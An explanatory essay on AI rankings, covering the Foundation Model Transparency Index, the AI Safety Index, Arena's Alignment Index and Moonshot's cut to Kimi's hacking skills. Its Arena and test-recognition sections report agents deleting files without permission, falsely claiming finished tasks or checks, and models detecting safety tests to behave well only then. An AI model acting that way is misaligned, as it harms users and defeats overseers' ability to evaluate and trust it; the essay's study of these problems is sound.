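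A Korean model may be worth having even if it never ranks near the top. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), Choi Byung-ho of Korea University says it has to suit the country's factories, language, culture and security needs, which a global benchmark barely tests. The work can also continue after the contest. *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a model for cybersecurity. A Korean company can already download a strong Chinese model and adapt it for far less than it would cost to train one from scratch, so how much the country should pay for independence from foreign suppliers depends largely on how likely they are to cut it off.

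## Rankings of AI safety and transparency

South Korea's contest had no separate category for safety, and most of the rankings that AI companies advertise have none either. If developers shift their work towards whatever a ranking measures, one that measured caution might lead them to compete on it. Researchers based mainly at Stanford University score how much developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices. Since October 2026, Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, has also ranked how well AI agents behave with real users.

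### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each developer on 100 questions about its main foundation model, a general-purpose AI model on which people build other products. A company earns a point for each question on which it discloses enough. Of these questions, 34 cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and the treatment of data workers. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them. The remaining 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

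*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper that introduced the project, lists encouraging developers to share more as one of its aims. For that first edition, the researchers collected public information on ten companies, scored it and let the companies object. The highest score was only 54 out of 100, but at least one company disclosed enough on 82 of the 100 questions. Most of the missing information was therefore of a kind that some competitor already published.

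For the second edition, in May 2024, the researchers asked 19 developers to write a report covering every question, and 14 did, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Companies could now gain points for information they first disclosed in these reports. For the third edition, in December 2025, the researchers rewrote many of the questions and scored 13 companies. Seven supplied reports, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both supplied reports for the 2024 edition.

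Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

In 2025 IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

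### Why transparency rose and then fell

The six companies gained 18 points in the second edition, while the overall average rose 21, so changes in which companies took part explain little of the improvement. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions, and every company scored in both years published some. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training.

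The companies published this information in reports written for the index, which makes it some of the best evidence in AI that a ranking changed conduct. It is less clear whether they were responding to the public score or to the request for information. A private questionnaire from a well-known university might have produced some of the same answers. The gains also varied widely. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had started near the bottom, rose by 50 and 29 points, while OpenAI gained one. The researchers credit the index only "in tandem with other interventions", and governments were preparing disclosure rules at the time.

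The overall average fell by 17 points in 2025, while the six companies' average fell by 11, so about a third of the decline came from the change in which companies the researchers scored. The new questions were also often more demanding. For example, the researchers asked for the five largest sources of each kind of training data and for more detail on what happens to users' data. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore have lost points, but measuring that loss would require scoring its old disclosures against the new questions.

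But the new questions applied to every company, and Amazon lost two points while Meta lost 29. Meta sent a report, so a missing report doesn't explain its drop. It may explain part of Mistral's 37-point drop, the largest, since Wan and colleagues find that companies score considerably higher when they write their own reports. However, Anthropic also stopped sending reports and lost only five points. Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

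Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, ranked in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. That would also explain why the companies near the bottom gained the most in 2024.

No company adequately reports how far its training data overlap with the tests it uses to advertise its model. This gap in disclosure affects nearly every other AI ranking, because outsiders can't tell how much the overlap has raised the scores.

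### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes safety grades for AI companies. Its staff collect public documents, test results and companies' answers to a survey. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A to F in six domains, and the institute averages the grades. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) names seven graders, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger. The panel judges companies against absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A.

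The six domains contain 37 indicators:

- risk assessment (6)
- current harms (9)
- safety frameworks, meaning a company's written rules for dangerous capabilities (4)
- existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's (4)
- governance and accountability (4)
- information sharing (10)

The first edition, in late 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic led with a C, the other five got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The two latest editions compare as follows:

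| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Average score, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
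| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI missed the 2.3 average required for a C+ by 0.02. If the seven experts count equally, a rating one step higher overall from one of them would have added about 0.04 and restored OpenAI's C+. The same change would have raised Anthropic to a B−. The low marks for existential safety are more consistent. Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that the companies received only Ds and Fs in that domain in December 2025. Seven months later, the best grade was a D+.

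### Did the grades change any policies?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks before the July 2026 edition. Meta's new framework contains more detail on how it identifies risks, and the company rose from sixth place to fourth. Meta's grade rose after its policy improved, but this does not show that the index prompted the improvement. The institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching, which would have been reason enough to update the documents.

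A documented response would be a company statement or internal record citing the grade as a reason for a change. The next best evidence would be a company adopting one of the institute's specific recommendations when no law required it and its competitors had not done the same. Updated frameworks alone meet neither standard. Answers to the institute's survey count as a modest response, because the questions cover matters that companies often keep private, such as whistleblower protection.

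Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the companies with the four highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Some cited what their competitors might do. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat but still ranked it first. A company can lower its standards and stay first if its rivals are no stricter, which limits how much any ranking can improve safety. Absolute grades should help with this problem, but Anthropic's overall grade did not fall either, presumably because the experts weighed the retreat against its better work elsewhere.

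### Documents and practice

The easiest way for a company to improve its grade is to publish a document. For each company, the Future of Life Institute lists ways to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". DeepSeek, for instance, could publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy. As with a national AI strategy, publishing the document is gaming only if the company doesn't do what it says.

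The institute rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but says that Meta undermined it in practice by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The experts also complain that several of the new safety frameworks lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release.

Experts assign the grades by judgment rather than by checklist, so they can give little credit to documents without substance. xAI updated its framework and still received a D for it, partly because its procedures did not tie release decisions to breaches of its thresholds. But the experts choose their own weights, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce a grade or tell whether it changed because of the company or the panel.

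The Transparency Index is harder to game in this way, since publishing information is what it is meant to encourage. But a company can be open without being safe, for example by honestly disclosing that it ran weak tests. Eight companies appear in the latest editions of both indices, in roughly the same order, with Anthropic first in each. The largest exception is DeepSeek, which is fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety. Some of the agreement probably comes from how the safety index is scored, because ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing and the experts can't reward precautions they don't know about.

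### Arena's Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that compares 27 models using 90,000 sessions in which people gave AI agents real work. An agent is a model that does a task in several steps, often by running programs or searching the web. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the index mainly covers whether a model takes actions the user did not request, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task, which Arena calls deceptive completion.

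Several OpenAI models did well in the preliminary ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and a Claude Fable model ninth. Arena found that newer generations of models behaved better, but that even the best sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never run.

The Alignment Index ranks models in a different order from rankings of ability. Claude Fable 5.2, released a month after the Alignment Index, leads Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) by 107 points. A customer using both lists may therefore have to choose between ability and good conduct.

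The data come from tasks that people wanted done. In one recent week, writing code made up 17.5 per cent of agent tasks and research 10.8 per cent, according to Arena. The sample is therefore realistic, but it is not well suited to measuring rare disasters. With 90,000 sessions spread over 27 models, each model has about 3,300 on average. If a model deletes files without permission once in every 1,000 sessions, Arena would expect about three cases, but another model with the same failure rate could easily show one or six.

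Arena says the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI behaves as people expect, and it presents itself as one. But it earns its income by selling evaluations to the developers it ranks. A TechCrunch podcast listing is titled *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. The conflict of interest is more serious for the Alignment Index than for the text leaderboard, where visitors' votes decide the result, because somebody has to define what counts as an unrequested action or a false claim of completion, and a strict definition could embarrass a large customer. Arena could reduce suspicion of bias by letting outsiders re-judge a sample of the sessions.

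### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a safety test can behave well during it, whatever it would do at other times. Tests of ability mostly lack this weakness, because a model that detects a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* draws a related distinction between tests of ability, which show what a model can do, and alignment tests, which must establish whether it would misbehave if it had the opportunity.

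According to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

A small invented example shows what this could do to a ranking:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in real use | 1.0% of tasks | 0.5% of tasks |
| Recognises a test, and then behaves perfectly | 80% of the time | Never |
| Misbehaves in testing | 0.2% of tasks | 0.5% of tasks |

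Model A looks safer but is twice as likely to cause trouble. Its developer may not have intended this, just as contamination can be accidental. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a safety test may end up with one that is better at recognizing the test, and a public ranking would increase the reward for passing.

Arena makes the same criticism of fixed tests, and live sessions are a sensible answer to it. A user who wants a program fixed gives the model few signs that anyone is examining its behavior. But Arena does not control what users ask, so it cannot set up the unusual situations in which a dangerous tendency might appear.

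### Moonshot gives up points

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, deliberately accepted a lower test score to limit misuse of its model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

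Moonshot had little to gain in safety rankings from leaving a dangerous skill out of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The latest editions of the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index did not include the company, and Arena had launched its Alignment Index before the model came out. On 22 November the model ranked 24th of 69 on the Coding Index, which gives no credit for leaving out a dangerous skill.

The sacrifice was limited, because the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 per cent, and Moonshot could advertise its restraint. Moonshot also published the model's weights on 4 November (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*), so outsiders can try to train the missing skill back in. Still, the decision shows that a company under strong competitive pressure can choose a lower score. It also shows why a hacking test is awkward as a leaderboard,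 since a model with a higher score is both more capable and more dangerous.

### Who acts on a safety rank?

Law schools feared a lower rank because applicants would go elsewhere, but sceptics doubt that anyone will leave an AI company because it got a D in existential safety. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, came close to conceding this in a Los Angeles Times story carried by Magzter, where he said that unregulated companies "just don't have the incentives to prioritize safety".

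The objection is strongest for catastrophic risks. Most victims of a disaster would be people who never bought the product, so a customer who pays more for a cautious developer gets only a tiny share of the benefit. The objection is weaker for the faults that Arena counts, because a customer whose files an agent deletes has an obvious reason to switch models.

Business buyers may also care about how a supplier is run. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) treats the grades as information about vendors, but warns that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers on the 2025 Transparency Index, all sell mainly to businesses. Their customers may demand to know where training data came from, but these companies may also have fewer valuable secrets to protect. However, Amazon, which Wan and colleagues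 also class as selling mainly to businesses, scored slightly below average.

Legislators can act on a ranking even if customers ignore it. According to Wan and colleagues, policymakers drew on the first Transparency Index for the disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act and for a bill in the US Congress. A list of 100 questions is useful to someone drafting a law, particularly if the results show that at least one company already answers most of them. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on several of the topics companies disclose least about, and they recommend considering regulation for those topics.
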